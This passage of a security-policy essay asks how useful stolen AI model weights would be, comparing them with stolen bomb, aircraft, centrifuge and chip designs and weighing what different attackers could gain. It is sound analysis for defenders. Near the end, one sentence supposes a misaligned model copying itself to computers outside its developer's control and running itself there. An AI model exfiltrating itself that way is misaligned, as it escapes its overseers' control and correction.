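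A bigger gap in the evidence is how long outsiders would need to work out an unpublished component, such as a new kind of attention, from the weights alone. LLaMA and Miqu had no unpublished components that mattered for running them. NovelAI had some, but its code leaked with the weights, and its hypernetworks were simple enough to support in about 90 lines of code.

The leaked files were also easier to use because Meta and Mistral had prepared them for approved outsiders to run. The leaks included whatever the developers had supplied to make the models work. Someone who breaks into a company's internal storage might instead find weights in a private format, split up to run on dozens of chips, with the code stored elsewhere.

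### A crowd or a paid team

The leaked models also had thousands of users, who tried them on different computers and for different purposes, reported faults in public and built on each other's work. An intelligence agency could not post a stolen model's error messages on a public forum to get help. It would also have to restrict the work to people it trusted, and perhaps to computers without an internet connection.

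A state could make up for much of this by assigning paid specialists. The crowd was large, but a few individuals did much of the essential work. For example, AUTOMATIC added support for hypernetworks, Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, and 152334H converted Miqu. A state could employ 30 skilled engineers full-time and give them proper servers, so they would not have to shrink the model to fit on a laptop. At an assumed $400,000 each per year, the engineers would cost $6 million for six months, about 3% of Gemini Ultra's reported training cost. They could also use all the free software that the open community has written since 2022, and they would not have to tell anyone what it was for.

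This reply is convincing for ordinary engineering, including most of the work the crowd did in these three cases. It is weaker for a design with unpublished operations, because hiring more people does not guarantee that anyone will have the right idea. The team would also have to run its own tests in place of the crowd's accidental testing. If all this took three months, the state would have lost half of a six-month lead over published models before it had a working copy.

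A developer could measure the delay directly by giving skilled engineers only the weight file, with no prior exposure to the model's code, and timing how long they took to match the original model's scores. No frontier developer appears to have published such an experiment.

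## Stolen weapon designs and what their copiers still had to build

Without a direct experiment, the history of weapons is some of the best evidence of how much work remains after a theft. Governments have obtained secret designs for atomic bombs, aircraft and uranium centrifuges. Successful copies took about two to ten years, and some attempts failed. But attackers have used stolen software weapons within weeks.

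### Skills that documents leave out

One reason for the delays is that the copiers lacked tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they keep their balance. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and sociologists later studied how it affects science and engineering.

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced the year before. He found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried (*The TEA Set*, Collins 1974). The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. The laboratories that succeeded had learned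 through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved from a laboratory with a working laser.

The laboratory that supplied the design gave the impression that the laser's electrodes needed an extremely precise shape, and one British group found them impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. The unsuccessful group had the correct equations, but neither it nor the designers knew which details mattered.

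Some of the missing information was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles proved the laboratory had built the laser, but that the detail in them was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A thief with the laboratory's internal documents would have had some of what the articles left out, but probably not all of it. When a much more detailed article was published, with scale drawings and part numbers, an American group that wanted to follow it first phoned the authors to check the measurements, and then decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

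### What nuclear weapons designers reported

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) applies the idea to nuclear weapons, whose basic physics has been public for decades. It draws on the history of weapons programs and on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories.

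The first American designers badly underestimated the work needed to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

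By the late 1980s, designers had powerful computers and decades of test results but still relied heavily on judgment. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. The United States had only about fifty good designers. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and given up. During production, designers also had to judge whether a component with a small scratch was still usable, and one laboratory handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system.

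Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress that calculations could not replace experience. But MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the minority who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge was important. A bigger limitation is that most of the designers had worked on sophisticated modern weapons, and their experience may not apply to a crude one.

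The history of Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, gives some support to the designers' account. It opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents but few people who had designed a weapon. Its first three tests failed or fell far short of expectations, and its first success came in March 1955. However, Livermore was trying new designs in those early tests, so its failures were not simply failures to copy.

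MacKenzie and Spinardi also argue that tacit knowledge can disappear. If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, people who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the old documents. A small example came later, in the 2000s, when the United States needed a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish old warheads. The original plant had closed, the records were poor and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers had trouble with the new material until they discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, which the people who first made Fogbank had not known.

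Institutions can prevent much of this loss if they keep people working. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, but its laboratories have used other experiments and supercomputers to train a new generation of weapons scientists, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that related industries preserve some of the skills, and that nobody would forget that such weapons are possible. But a thief is in much the same position as a later generation that has the documents and never met the people who wrote them.

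### The Soviet and British atomic bombs

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description and detailed diagram of the American plutonium bomb. Later that year the information reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work. Khariton's team was already working on its own bomb but decided it would be safer to copy one that worked. The Soviet Union tested the copy on August 29, 1949. Copying the bomb took about four years, slightly longer than the Americans needed to develop the original.

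The Soviet Union had no plutonium and very little uranium to make it from. In 1945 a Soviet team found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which probably saved about a year. The first production reactor did not start until June 1948, and making enough plutonium for a bomb took another year. Fuchs's information helped indirectly, because Soviet leaders knew that the plutonium bomb had worked and could concentrate on plutonium instead of pursuing several materials with equal urgency.

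The design also took a great deal of work. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the design center, officials wondered why the project needed so many, but it eventually needed many times that number. According to Khariton, Soviet scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the engineering caused more trouble than the nuclear physics, and that an experienced mechanical engineer had to take charge of it in 1948.

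Soviet scientists also repeated some of the work because their leaders suspected that the stolen documents might be a deception and wanted them checked. The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so by his estimate the stolen design saved two or three years.

About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, an advantage the Soviet Union lacked. After the United States ended cooperation in 1946, the scientists wrote down what they remembered in a working manual. Britain also set out to copy the American bomb but took five years, from 1947 to 1952. The scientists knew what the finished parts should look like but often did not know how to make them, and none had seen every part of the work. The team also changed the design partway through because of safety worries.

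If personal experience were the main constraint, Britain should have finished faster than the Soviet Union. It took longer, probably because it had less money and less equipment for producing plutonium, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. Each country also had to produce its plutonium while it worked on the bomb, so, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, we can't tell from the dates how long the design work alone would have taken.

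### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 as exactly as possible. Engineers took one aircraft apart and measured its parts, kept another for reference and used the third for flight training. The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered service about two years later. Soviet factories built more than 800.

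The engineers had a complete aircraft and could see the exact shape of every part, but they still had to work out how to make the parts. American factories used sheet metal measured in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled it in metric thicknesses, so the engineers had to recalculate the strength of many parts and choose the nearest suitable sheet. The finished aircraft weighed only about 1% more than the original. They did not copy the American engine, because Soviet engineers had already developed one of similar power.

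Tupolev's bureau had designed large aircraft for two decades and was working on its own four-engine bomber when Stalin ordered it to copy the B-29. The Soviet Union also had aircraft factories with experienced workers. The project still involved hundreds of factories and institutes, many of which had to learn to make new materials and instruments. A country without an aircraft industry might have been unable to build any copies from the same three B-29s.

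### Centrifuges in Pakistan and Libya

Centrifuges enrich uranium by increasing the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs use. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company that supplied Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of Urenco's suppliers.

The list was valuable because Pakistan could not make many of the parts. Its agents bought them, along with machine tools and other equipment, from European companies, often before export controls covered those items. Khan's experience also helped. It covered only part of the technology, but Pakistan's trained engineers and scientists could learn the rest. Pakistan enriched a small amount of uranium in 1978 and had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft.

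Pakistani engineers similarly needed several years to master an important part of a bomb design that China had already tested and, according to US officials, given to Pakistan. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a US official as saying that having a recipe does not mean you can "make a cake on the first try".

Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to other countries. In 1995 Libya decided to revive its nuclear program, and two years later it began to receive equipment from the network. It bought designs, complete centrifuges and parts for more, and ordered 10,000 machines of a more advanced type. When Libya gave up the program in December 2003, it had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges and had enriched no uranium. It had also bought documents describing a nuclear weapon, but told international inspectors that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate them.

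Libya lacked parts as well as specialists. Many of the parts it had ordered had not arrived, and in October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying thousands of them. Libya might eventually have succeeded if all the parts had arrived and the network had kept helping. Pakistan got much further because it could use the designs itself and solve problems when a supplier refused to sell something.

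Iraq's program also shows the limits of buying equipment. Starting in the mid-1970s, Iraq bought specialized machines from several Western countries and obtained published research and relevant computer programs. By 1991 it still had no bomb, and one assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi cite called the shortage of skilled people its "nuclear Achilles heel". But an Israeli air raid had disabled Iraq's reactor in 1981, and experts disagree about how close the program was to success.

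### Whether advanced weapons have become harder to copy

Most of these copies date from the first decades after the Second World War. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons are much harder to imitate. A copier gains an advantage only if it can easily acquire the industrial skills to use a foreign design and if the original developer's know-how spreads easily. The paper argues that both conditions often held around 1900 but rarely hold for the most advanced weapons today.

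Their main reason is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. Every part has to work with others, and the number of possible pairs among N parts is

N × (N − 1) / 2.

An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs of parts, while one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, so these figures greatly exaggerate the testing needed, but they help explain why the difficulty can grow faster than the number of parts.

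Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to imitate a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany quickly caught up with Britain's new Dreadnought battleships, despite several disadvantages. China struggled to match the US F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive foreign trade and investment and heavy use of cyber espionage. In 2016 the Chinese businessman Su Bin pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring to steal data on military aircraft, including the F-22. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22.

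In an interview for *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that stolen plans may be incomplete or out of date, and may not explain how to produce a material or fit the parts together. China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but Gilli said that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. China has since put its own engines in the J-20 and built hundreds of the aircraft, so the obstacle delayed China for a long time but did not stop it.

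Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) responded to the article's argument in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. The Gillis told Gady that the most common objection came from political scientists, who thought a sufficiently determined state would find a way. The Gillis replied that some production skills take years to learn however much a government wants them. That is a good answer to the claim that a determined state could catch up quickly, but a less convincing reason to expect a lasting lead, since such a state can keep paying people to practise.

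Another objection is that a rival need not match the best version of a weapon. The F-22 is especially hard to copy, and a state could gain a great deal from copying simpler weapons or from building a slightly worse fighter in large numbers. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to a strategy of absorbing technology, and cites a 2021 Pentagon report that placed China "at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies". It also lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology among the limits of this strategy.

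Using a weapon well requires knowledge too. According to a US Air Force analysis reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), China pays too much attention to stealth technology itself, while American success came from treating stealth as one part of a larger air campaign. The Air Force may be flattering its own methods when it assesses a rival, but a thief would not learn how to run such a campaign from the plans for an aircraft.

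### Stolen software weapons

Software can be copied exactly, so a thief does not have to manufacture it. On April 14, 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Four weeks later, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread between computers by itself, locked their files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

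The attackers did not need a factory or special materials, and their program ran mostly on the victims' computers. The published files included software with menus for operating the tools. The attackers did need some skill to combine EternalBlue with their own file-locking program, an earlier version of which had appeared before the leak.

The attackers' own work on WannaCry was not very good. The program had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid, and it brought in only about $140,000 in the months after the attack. A security researcher largely stopped it on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The attack was still enormously disruptive, because an attacker who wants to cause damage can tolerate faults that would ground an aircraft.

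The tool had also begun to lose value before the leak, because Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March. WannaCry mainly affected computers whose owners had not installed the fix. In late June, enough computers were still vulnerable for another attack, NotPetya, to use the same tool and cause an estimated $10 billion in damage.

### Materials, equipment and people

In the weapon cases, a copier who already has the design still needs materials, production equipment and experienced people. The materials, such as plutonium or aircraft metal, go into each finished weapon. The equipment includes reactors, factories and machine tools. The people know how to use the equipment and what to do when the design is unclear or something goes wrong.

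| Case | Materials | Production equipment | Practised people | Time to first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Uranium scarce, no plutonium | Had to build reactors and plants | Strong physicists, too few production engineers at first | 4 years to a test |
| Tu-4 | Some metals and other materials were new | Existing aircraft factories | Experienced aircraft designers | Under 2 years to first flight |
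| Pakistan's centrifuges | Bought many abroad | Bought much of it abroad | Khan and engineers who learned on the job | About 10 years to enough uranium for a weapon |
| Libya's centrifuges | Bought parts, many undelivered | Bought, incomplete | Very few | None after 8 years |
| NSA tools | None | Ordinary computers | Programmers who could already write malicious software | 4 weeks to an attack |

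Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a longer list of what a state needs to acquire nuclear weapons. Besides materials, plants and specialists, it includes money, a place to test the weapon, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Such institutions are easy to overlook, but a state may employ hundreds of good engineers and still fail to organize their work.

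The three requirements also differ in how often a copier has to meet them. Every additional bomb needs more plutonium, but one reactor can produce it for many bombs, and experienced engineers can train others. If a copier can work on all three at once, the slowest determines how long the project takes. But people often can't practise until they have the equipment, so a late shipment of machines can also delay their training. Chip manufacturers face this problem with lithography machines.

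Governments can restrict materials and equipment by inspecting shipments and controlling exports. Skills are harder to control because they move with people, as Khan's return to Pakistan showed, but a copier cannot acquire them just by stealing more documents. Hiring someone who has done the work before can save years. For a thief with an AI company's secrets, the nearest equivalent would be recruiting the company's engineers.

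## Stolen chip designs, and whether weights are a design or a product

Computer chips are a closer comparison for AI models than bombs or aircraft, because a chip design, like a model's weights, is a set of files that a thief can copy exactly. But turning those files into chips takes an extremely specialized factory, and countries that copied foreign designs have found the factory much harder to reproduce than the designs.

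### From a layout to a working chip

A chip's layout is a set of drawings, one for each layer of the chip. The factory, or fab, starts with a polished disk of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the film from a plate called a mask. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, add new material and clean the surface before the next layer. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. The layout specifies the patterns but not the temperatures, gas mixtures and timings for each step. These are part of the process recipe, which chipmakers develop by experiment and keep secret.

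Each layer has to line up with the ones below it. The Dutch company ASML, which dominates the market for lithography machines, sells models that align layers to within 2.5 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) while processing 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Poor alignment can ruin a chip, and so can a speck of dust. The share of chips that work is called the yield. If fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, it is about

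Y = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A large AI processor covers about 8 square centimeters. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 45% of such processors work, but with 0.5 only 2% do. The wafer costs the same either way, so each working processor costs about 25 times as much in the worse fab. For a chip of 1 square centimeter, the yield would fall only from 90% to 61%. Manufacturers can rescue some large chips by switching off the faulty parts, but a fab that makes small chips profitably may still be unable to make AI processors at a reasonable cost.

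Chipmakers buy their machines from specialized suppliers. Tokyo Electron, for example, makes machines that coat, etch and clean wafers (Fortune, 2025). The most advanced lithography machines come only from ASML. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*).

The machines also need constant maintenance. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have prepared for a loss of official servicing by using outside engineers and gray-market parts on older ASML machines. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban servicing some machines that Chinese companies have already installed.

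### The Soviet policy of copying

In the early 1960s a Soviet student, Boris Malin, returned from a year in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits that Texas Instruments sold. Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, ordered engineers to copy it "one-for-one". CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) quotes this account from *Chip War*, Chris Miller's history of the chip industry. Copying became general policy. In the 1970s the Soviet Union and its allies built the Ryad family of computers, modeled on IBM's, but in the first five years they produced only 10% to 15% of the number planned.

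The Soviet Union also sought the equipment needed to make chips. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) counted more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment acquired in about a decade, often through traders who falsified licenses or invented customers. In one year in the early 1970s, the illegal purchases included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces, ten machines for aligning masks and three chip testers. Soviet engineers also copied the design of an American memory tester, which saved them several hundred person-years of work.

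The Pentagon estimated that the West led in microelectronics by 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s but by only four to six years in 1985, and it attributed most of the change to this equipment. If the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles every two years, the best Western chips had 32 to 64 times as many transistors as the best Soviet chips in the mid-1970s, and four to eight times as many in 1985. The Pentagon wanted tighter export controls, so it had a reason to emphasize Soviet gains. Even so, it expected the Soviet Union to keep depending on the West for new ideas.

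Other American intelligence papers describe problems inside the factories. CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* cites a report that East German mask-alignment equipment was a main cause of low yields. In another case, East German furnaces worked so badly that the operators stopped using them. Testers built in the Soviet bloc were simpler, manually operated copies of Western ones. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* lists delayed maintenance and poor customer support among the reasons Soviet computers performed badly, and gives similar reasons for the lag in microelectronics.

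The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) examined how the Soviet Union used equipment it had legally imported for civilian industry. Getting a new import from first interest to factory operation generally took two to seven years, partly because officials restricted contact between Soviet engineers and the foreign suppliers who could have taught them. The paper also argued that engineers who studied an imported machine might see exactly what its designers had done but still be "ill prepared" to develop it further, because they had not done the design work themselves. Defense projects got imports running much faster, so the delays may have been shorter for military chips.

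Miller emphasizes economics instead. In an interview published by Big Think, he says the Soviets "succeeded in copying" but remained behind because American companies kept moving ahead. Those companies had a huge civilian market to pay for research, and suppliers in Asia and Europe. The Soviet Union had neither, so missing know-how was not the only reason it failed to catch up.

### A stolen process at TSMC

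A recent case in Taiwan involved secrets from a working chip factory. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures chips that companies such as Nvidia and Apple design. Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC before joining Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. According to WOKV, a US radio station, a judge found that Chen had probably used contacts with former colleagues to get TSMC's trade secrets, and that Chen photographed, copied and passed on the material.

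According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, prosecutors said in August 2025 that the aim was to help Tokyo Electron win more equipment orders from TSMC. In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other former TSMC employees to between two and six years. Newsday reports that the court also fined Tokyo Electron 150 million Taiwan dollars, about $4.8 million.

The secrets were useful to Tokyo Electron because it already made chipmaking machines and wanted to sell more of them to the same customer. A company that didn't make such machines could have done very little with the photographs. Nobody in this case was trying to build a rival fab.

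### China's attempt to build EUV machines

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a very short wavelength to print the smallest features on a chip. An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, heating the tin to 200,000 degrees Celsius so that it gives off this light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, because the Dutch government has blocked the sales under US pressure.

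Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a secret Chinese project completed a prototype chipmaking machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. China had recruited experts from abroad with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, and some worked in the laboratory under false names. Reuters' main sources, two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, said that reverse-engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

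The project also salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others secondhand. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them, and get a bonus when they succeed. A camera films each desk. But the recruits could not supply mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, and poor optics are the main reason the prototype lags behind ASML's machines. An ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that size, the Chinese team made its prototype many times larger to get more power.

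Tom's Hardware reports that by August 2026 the prototype had produced EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer. Brightness is also a problem, because ASML's production machines generate about 600 watts and a research group in Harbin has reached about 100. In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed a light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives its output as 15 watts. All else being equal, exposing a wafer with it would take 40 times as long as with one of ASML's.

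China still depends on foreign parts for the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Tom's Hardware reports Chinese plans to build about five of the most advanced DUV machines in 2026, compared with roughly 130 a year from ASML. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the leading Chinese machine uses a kind of Zeiss lens sold only to ASML.

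Forecasts for Chinese EUV differ partly because they cover different milestones. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Langdao Silex expects to sell its light source within three to five years, but experts doubt that China can develop a viable lithography machine within a decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Low and colleagues use the late 2030s as their starting estimate for large-scale commercial production.

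ASML's history supports a later date. The company built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and shipped early machines to customers in 2006, and the first commercial chips made with EUV came in 2019. At the same pace, China would have commercial chips in 2038 if its 2025 prototype corresponds to the 2006 machines, or in 2043 if it corresponds to the 2001 prototype. China can move faster because it knows which approach worked and has people who used it, but it often cannot buy from the world's best suppliers, as ASML could.

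### Know-how written down for AI agents

The lithography effort shows how much a copier needs besides the design. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, used it as an example in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2026. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) argues that building an EUV machine is difficult even with stolen designs. Keeping it running then takes decades of experience that has so far existed mainly in the minds of teams of engineers.

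Lohn warns that this protection is weakening. AI agents work better when they have plenty of information, so companies are recording more of what their employees know in a form that software can read. A thief who copies those records gets some of the experience along with the design.

The testimony gives no example of a thief who has done this. Earlier attempts to write down expertise often disappointed, as when an American bomb designer gave up on a classified textbook. But a maintenance agent could log every fault, what the engineers tried and which repair worked, without anyone having to write a textbook. After several years the log might contain thousands of cases, though it would still omit anything engineers did by hand and never described.

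AI companies are probably more exposed to this than ASML, because nearly all their work happens on computers. Their agents' instructions and logs may describe failed experiments, faults in the serving software and how engineers fixed them. Product code can also reveal a company's methods. Lohn notes that the Claude Code source Anthropic accidentally published included a routine for corrupting models that try to copy the company's product. If a developer guards its weights but lets many employees and agents read these records, a thief could steal the know-how instead of having to work it out.

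### Where weights fit in the comparison

The stages of making a chip correspond fairly well to those of making a model. The architecture code resembles a chip layout, because both describe something that has to be made before it works. The training recipe, which covers the choice of data, the settings, the graders and the order of the stages, resembles a fab's process recipe. The training run corresponds to manufacturing, because it uses the expensive equipment, can fail in ways that only experienced people recognize, and produces the weights.

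| Chips | AI models | What someone who stole only this would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Architecture code | A recipe, materials or data, a fab or training cluster, and experienced people |
| Process recipe | Training recipe | Materials or data, a fab or training cluster, and experienced people |
| Finished chip | Weights | A device to put the chip in, or chips and software to run the model |

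A weight file is therefore a product rather than a design. Copying it lets a thief skip the training run, whereas someone who copied the plans for a bomb or a chip would still have to manufacture it. Unlike a physical product such as a chip, a stolen weight file can also be copied as often as the thief likes. Each copy is identical to a model that the developer has already tested, so the thief doesn't lose some of them to defects, as a chip manufacturer does.

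The thief needs hardware to run the model, but a few rented servers are enough for one copy, and they are much more ordinary than a fab or a plutonium reactor.

Chip manufacturing is also available for hire, since TSMC makes chips from other companies' designs. A thief with a complete layout could in principle place an order through a front company. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after a chip made for that customer turned up in a Huawei AI processor, so a disguised order can succeed. But the thief would have to give the manufacturer the design, wait months and hope that nobody recognized it. The layout would also have to suit that manufacturer's process.

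The training recipe fits the chip comparison better than the weights do. Like the TSMC secrets, it is valuable mainly to an organization that already has the equipment and people to use it. The CIA's point about imported machines applies too, because engineers who receive a finished model did not run the experiments behind it and may be poorly prepared to build the next one.

Unlike an ordinary product, a stolen model can help the thief make its successor, for example as a teacher in distillation. In that way it resembles the Western machines that the Soviet Union put into its chip factories, which seem to have helped it more than copying finished chips did. A rival AI company could use stolen weights this way, though it would still need its own training cluster.

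### Two objections

One objection is that AI chips are scarce manufactured goods, so stealing the weights only shifts the manufacturing problem to the chips. This is a serious problem for a Chinese company that wants to serve a stolen model to millions of people, because having the model doesn't help it get more chips. Reuters reports that export restrictions have limited Huawei's production of advanced chips, and Low and colleagues call lithography a crucial bottleneck for China's AI chips.

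The objection is much weaker for smaller uses. A country that cannot make enough AI chips still has the ones it has made, bought or smuggled, and Lohn puts the value of smuggled chips in the billions of dollars. It can run a stolen model on some of these chips and later use them for something else, whereas a bomb consumes its plutonium. Without the theft, the same chips could have run the best published model, so the thief gains the difference between what the two models can do with them.

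The other objection is that running a large cluster takes experienced people. Even experienced companies make mistakes when they serve open-weight models, and faults lowered the quality of Claude for weeks. An operator with thousands of chips also has to deal with broken hardware, overloaded networks and uneven traffic. An organization that has never done this would probably waste a large share of its chips at first.

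However, these skills are far more common than the ability to build an EUV machine, which only one company makes commercially. Many companies serve open-weight models to the public. Their engineers have used much the same chips and free software that a thief would use, and many have worked on several models. A state could hire such people or train others on published models before it stole anything.

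Mistakes also do less damage than in chipmaking and are quicker to correct. A badly configured server produces poor answers until someone fixes it, and the team can try again within minutes. A fab may not discover a bad process step until it has ruined weeks of production. The need for experienced people is therefore likely to delay a large deployment by months, rather than the decade or more that separates China from commercial EUV chips. The delay could be longer if the model contains operations that nobody outside the developer understands.

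### AI agents in place of experts

Coding agents may now supply some of this expertise. Open-weight models already program well, and a thief can download one before stealing anything. The *Athanor* experiment in post-training and the automated improvement of GPT-5.4's harness suggest that agents can also do more specialized work.

AI agents should be good at the parts of a thief's work that a program can check, and could run many trials at once, but they would be less reliable where there is no way to measure success. Even the engineer who repaired Kimi K2 on vLLM relied on Moonshot's reference results and help from its staff.

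An unpublished operation would be harder still. AI systems might do well, because they have become good at research in areas where they can check their own answers. But there appears to be no published trial in which agents reconstructed an unknown frontier design from its weights, or in which people without experience serving models used agents to set up a large cluster.

Agents would be particularly useful to a thief who has to keep the work secret. An intelligence agency can run a published model on its own isolated servers, so it does not have to vet more engineers or send error messages to an outside company. Once the stolen model works well enough to write code, it can help repair its own serving software, though this may add little if published models already do that well.

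Agents are a weaker substitute for experience in physical manufacturing. They can suggest why a lithography machine has lost power, but someone has to open it, replace the part and see whether the repair worked. A better mirror takes months to make, however quickly an agent designs it. For now, AI is probably reducing the difficulty of using stolen weights faster than the difficulty of building machines from stolen designs.

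The know-how that companies record for their own agents could change this. The CIA's 1984 paper cited studies showing that technology spreads better through personal contact than through documents alone. An agent with years of a supplier's maintenance records would be somewhere between a manual and an experienced colleague, because an engineer could describe a fault and ask what had fixed it before.

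## What different attackers gain

The value of a stolen model depends on who has it. A company or government that already employs AI engineers and runs data centers can supply most of what it needs besides the weights, while a small group has to rely on what it can rent or download. Attackers also differ in what they could do without the theft, because anyone can use a published model but only a few organizations can train their own.

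### Four kinds of attacker

The table assumes that the attacker has the whole deployment package.

| Attacker | Already has | Can rent, buy or download | Cannot easily get | Uses this leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small criminal group | Some programming skill | Servers for one or two copies, free serving software and harnesses | Thousands of chips, specialists in model design | Hacking and fraud with a few copies |
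| Mid-sized state | Intelligence service, engineers, some chips | Specialists, about a thousand more chips | A large training cluster, enough chips for its whole population | Hacking, spying and some research |
| Leading state with large data centers | Tens of thousands of chips or more, domestic AI companies | Most other things it needs | Spare chips for mass use | All uses, though mass use would take chips from its own developers |
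| Rival developer | Training cluster, serving engineers, its own harness and training pipeline | More chips, within export limits | The original training recipe, a legal way to sell the model | Distillation and faster research |

The table covers what each attacker could do with a copy, not whether it could steal one. A small criminal group would have trouble breaking into a leading AI company but might buy a copy or download a leaked one. If that copy were only a weight file and the model's design were unpublished, the group could probably do nothing with it. The other three attackers could assign specialists to the problem. The rival developer would have the best chance, since its engineers design similar models.

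A mid-sized state could make extensive use of a stolen model even without AI companies of its own. At $40,000 each, 1,000 chips would cost $40 million. They would fill 125 of the eight-chip servers in the earlier trillion-weight example and produce about 15 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the state would need nine days to match the output of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. A model that needed ten times as much chip time per token would take three months.

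In listing reasons for stealing weights, Banerjee also mentions a misaligned model that might copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. Such a model could write much of its own serving software, but it would still need chips that somebody pays for and maintains.

### The lead over free models

A thief gains only a stolen model's lead over the best open-weight model, so the size of that lead matters. Researchers often measure it as a lag, the time open-weight models take to match a closed one.

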